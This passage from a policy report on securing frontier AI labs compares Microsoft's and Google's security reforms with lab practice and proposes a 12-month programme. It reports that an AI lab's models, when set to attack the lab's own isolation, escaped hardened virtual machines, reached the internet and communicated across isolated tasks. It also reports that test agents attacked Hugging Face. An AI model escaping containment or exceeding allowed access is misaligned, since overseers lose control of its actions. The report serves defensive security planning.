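A gate at release also comes too late for some of the worst risks. A thief can steal weights as soon as training produces them, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. OpenAI has therefore added an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, according to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, goes further, arguing that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable, like those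 used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and a gate that depends on documents nobody yet knows how to write well could easily become a formality.

### Employees are easier to control than agents

BeyondCorp should be easier for a lab of 1,000 people to implement than it was for Google, because the lab has fewer laptops and fewer old applications.

The design doesn't carry over well to AI agents. An agent has no laptop whose patches a system can check, and it may already be running inside the network with valid credentials when it starts to misbehave. The lab has to limit what each workload can reach, so that taking over one program doesn't give access to the internet or the rest of the company. OpenAI has been building such limits, and in October it had its strongest models attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports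 that the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet, and communicated between tasks that were meant to be isolated. Microsoft had no such testers in 2002, and a lab that has them should use them all the time. But OpenAI concluded from the July incident that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

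The changes to credentials are the easiest to copy. Security keys for every employee are cheap, and a young company has few systems that accept only a password. A lab can also give programs and agents credentials that expire within minutes or hours. It still has to switch off the old methods, as Google did.

Revoking credentials doesn't disable model weights that have already been stolen. Encrypting the saved copies of the weights, as OpenAI now does for Astra, helps because a thief also needs the encryption key. A lab can keep that key in tamper-resistant hardware, but the computers that run the model still have to decrypt the weights first.

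### Who decides

OpenAI's written decision process resembles Microsoft's old one. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. "Leadership" is vaguer than Microsoft's requirement that two named executives sign for an exception, and a lab should name the executives who decide.

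Being smaller helps an AI lab here. Almost no dispute at Microsoft can reach Satya Nadella, but the chief executive of a lab with 1,000 staff could settle one disputed risk a week in person.

Microsoft's bonus formula isn't worth copying. It put very little of Nadella's pay at stake, and lab employees often hold shares whose value depends far more on the next model than any bonus does.

Under the same framework, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Microsoft's gate had no such clause, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's. There is a case for the clause when the risk is misuse by customers, since one careful lab can't remove a danger that a careless one has already released. But a competitor's release is no reason to guard weights less closely or to let test agents reach the internet, so a lab should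 exclude weight security and the isolation of test agents from any such clause.

### Young companies with other people's computers

Labs have much less old software than Microsoft had in 2023, but the advantage is smaller than it seems because research code ages quickly. A training script that a researcher wrote in a hurry two years ago, and that three teams now depend on, is effectively legacy software. OpenAI, founded in 2015, still had to remove shared services and standing privileges from its research systems in August.

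A bigger difference is that Google owned the network it rebuilt, while a lab that rents its servers relies on another company's staff, sign-in system and signing keys. The Storm-0558 intrusion showed what can happen to customers when an attacker obtains a provider's signing key. The lab can hold its own encryption keys and use the contract to require logs and early warning of security problems, but it still has to take much of the provider's security on trust. It should ask the provider the questions the Board asked Microsoft, such as how old the oldest active signing key is.

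The Security Development Lifecycle assumed that someone could review a design before Windows developers built it, but an AI researcher may think of an experiment at lunch and run it that afternoon. Reviewing every experiment would be impractical, so the lab should approve environments instead. Researchers could run whatever they liked inside an isolated environment, and would need permission only to open a connection, bring in a more capable model or take out a large file.

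### What strict security costs research

Even researchers who take security seriously expect it to slow them down a lot. They will have to wait for approval to run an experiment or use a tool, and wait for someone to lift a lock triggered by a false alarm. They will hear about fewer of other teams' results. If the lab replaces public software with its own, the new tools may contain flaws that years of wide use had removed from the old ones.

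Safety research may suffer most, because much of it involves probing the most capable model available, sometimes by examining the weights directly, and a secure lab restricts that access. OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by moving safety and alignment workloads to its new environments first, and other labs should do the same.

Measurements of the resources security work requires are rare. OpenAI says its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it). If monitored inference made up 40% of a lab's computing, monitoring would add another 8% to the total. OpenAI also says the work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure.

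*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, accepts that a 10% slowdown from tighter security might hurt one lab against its rivals, but argues that the United States would be far better off if every lab accepted it than if China stole everything. He also argues that tightening security gradually is less disruptive than a sudden crackdown later. OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 supports this, since it had to stop research to install controls it could have added over the previous two years. Aschenbrenner adds that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

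A rough calculation shows where the argument about slowdown is weak. A lab that works 10% more slowly loses about five weeks a year. If it leads by six months and a theft would wipe out that lead, the security makes up for the lost time only if it cuts the yearly chance of such a theft by about 20 percentage points. With a lead of three months, the cut has to be about 40 points. So a lab gains less commercially from protecting its lead when its rivals are close behind. The calculation leaves out the harm a thief might do with the model. Preventing that harm is the better reason for the security, and one that a lab's competitors share. Mitch and colleagues also warn that a lab may have less incentive to invest in security if it believes its peers are not investing.

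Altman told employees in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, Siddiqui reported, though agreement could be hard to reach. A common security standard would be easier to agree on, and would remove much of the disadvantage a lab faces if it tightens security before its rivals do.

### Acting before a breach

Microsoft and Google both began overhauling their security cultures after an attack, which suggests that companies need an attack to prompt such a change. AI labs' record is somewhat more encouraging.

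| Date | What the lab did | Had something gone wrong? | How comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI delayed a model whose weights anyone could download | No | Weakly; the worry was misuse |
| December 2025 | OpenAI began planning as if new models could pose "high" risk | No known incident | Weakly; no work stopped |
| April 2026 | Anthropic put security ahead of research and features | No reported theft | Closely |
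| August 2026 | OpenAI paused training and slowed GPT-6 Astra | Yes, at Hugging Face | Closely, but after the event |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Not with that model | In part |

Altman said OpenAI delayed its open-source model in 2025 because once weights are out, "they can’t be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). In *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*, Coulton (2025) reported the December change and a Frontier Risk Council of outside security experts to advise the company.

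The August slowdown had several causes. OpenAI had just found that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model over such concerns. But the Hugging Face break-in had already happened, and just over a week before OpenAI's 18 August announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened action against companies that did not slow down, according to TechSpot. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the test result alone would have led to the slowdown.

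A lab can act without first suffering a breach. The best example is Anthropic's April effort, in which the company was responding to attacks it expected.

Both labs prepared for the danger they had in mind. Anthropic prepared for theft and overlooked tests run by outside partners. OpenAI prepared for dangerous models and concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it thought riskiest, so it did not monitor some runs in which models used tools. An actual attack shows a company what it had not thought of. A lab that wants to learn this without suffering the damage has to hire outsiders to attack it.

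A lab also needs to decide in advance what would make it stop. Nine companies' safety policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and 11 cover the security of model weights, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 comparison. When a model crosses a written threshold, someone has to respond, so the threshold can force a lab to act without a breach. Labs could write similar triggers for security, such as stopping training if an outside team reached the weights or a serious flaw went unfixed for 60 days.

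### A 12-month programme for a lab of 1,000 people

The illustrative programme below assumes a lab that rents its computing power, has about 300 engineers who run or build shared systems, and has not recently been attacked. A lab whose agents can already attack other systems should cut the agents' internet access on the first day, before starting the rest of the programme.

| Months | Step | Owner | Evidence of completion | Likely failure |
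|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the weights, secrets and systems that matter most; name who may accept each risk, and for how long | Chief executive | A signed list with no blanks | The security chief gets the title but can't reassign anyone |
| 1–2 | Hire outsiders to attack the lab and review past decisions | A committee of the board | An unedited report to the directors | The contract excludes research clusters or outside testers |
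| 2–3 | Issue security keys, switch off weaker sign-in and cut standing access to weights | Security chief | Sign-in by the old methods fails; a short list of accounts can reach weights | The help desk still resets accounts over the phone |
| 3 | Train staff and rehearse the halt with one team | Heads of engineering and research | The pilot team meets its exit criteria | Leaders skip the rehearsal to save time |
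| 4 | Halt other work for 300 engineers | The same two heads, jointly | Security staff confirm that each team has met its criteria | Teams drift back to features in the third week |
| 5–7 | Move research workloads to isolated environments, safety research first | Head of infrastructure | Outsiders' agents fail to get out | Temporary exceptions never expire |
| 6–9 | Check user and device for code, weights and administrators' tools | Security chief | An unknown laptop is refused, even with a correct password | Bad records lock out people who need to work |
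| 8–10 | Require approval before large training runs, internal use and release | Head of safety, with the chief executive signing exceptions | A log of decisions, including delays | A rival's launch turns every exception into an emergency |
| 11–12 | Repeat the attack from months 1–2 | The same board committee | How far the attackers got and how soon staff noticed, compared with the first attempt | The lab changes the test and loses the comparison |

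The halt starts in the fourth month so that the lab has time to prepare, as Microsoft did before halting Windows development. Measures that take little effort and need no halt come earlier. The gates come late because reviewers need safe environments to send people to, and will soon be overruled if they can only say no.

Pausing 300 engineers for four weeks uses 1,200 engineer-weeks, or about 23 engineer-years, which is 2.3% of the lab's staff time for the year. The Windows stoppage used about 60 times as much engineering time. If an engineer costs $600,000 a year including overheads, the lab's pause costs about $14 million.

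Idle computers could cost more than the engineers. If the lab spends $1 billion a year on computing and a quarter of it sits unused for the four weeks, it wastes about $19 million. The lab should therefore stop only the training runs that fail its new requirements. It should also budget for six weeks, because the Windows stoppage took longer than planned.

A year isn't long enough to finish this work, since Google took several years just to move its employees off the old network. After 12 months, this lab would have protected its most valuable systems but would still have many lesser ones to do. The outsiders' second attack is the best test of its progress, because the lab can complete every other row and still be easy to steal from.

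### How far three cases can be stretched

The three cases come from only two companies. Both were large and rich enough to assign thousands of engineers to security without risking bankruptcy, which many labs could not do.

The Microsoft and Google cases are also well known because the companies responded. Most of Aurora's other victims kept quiet. Some may have taken the same steps and been breached again, and others may have done very little and avoided another breach. Nobody can calculate a success rate from only the victims who chose to describe what they changed. Even Microsoft's successful response in 2002 did not prevent its security failure in 2023.

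Mitch and colleagues face a similar difficulty with the rules they studied, which partly reflect the politics of their time, and they decline to call any of them best practice. The same caution is right here, although the case for some measures depends little on what happened at Microsoft and Google. A security key won't sign for a fake website, whether it is used at Google or in a lab of 50 people, and anyone can test this. The case for blocking outgoing connections by default is nearly as strong. The evidence for a chief executive's memo, a new reporting line or a bonus comes almost entirely from one or two companies, where many other things were changing at once. A lab should install the keys without waiting for more evidence, and be ready to drop the bonus if nobody behaves differently after a year.
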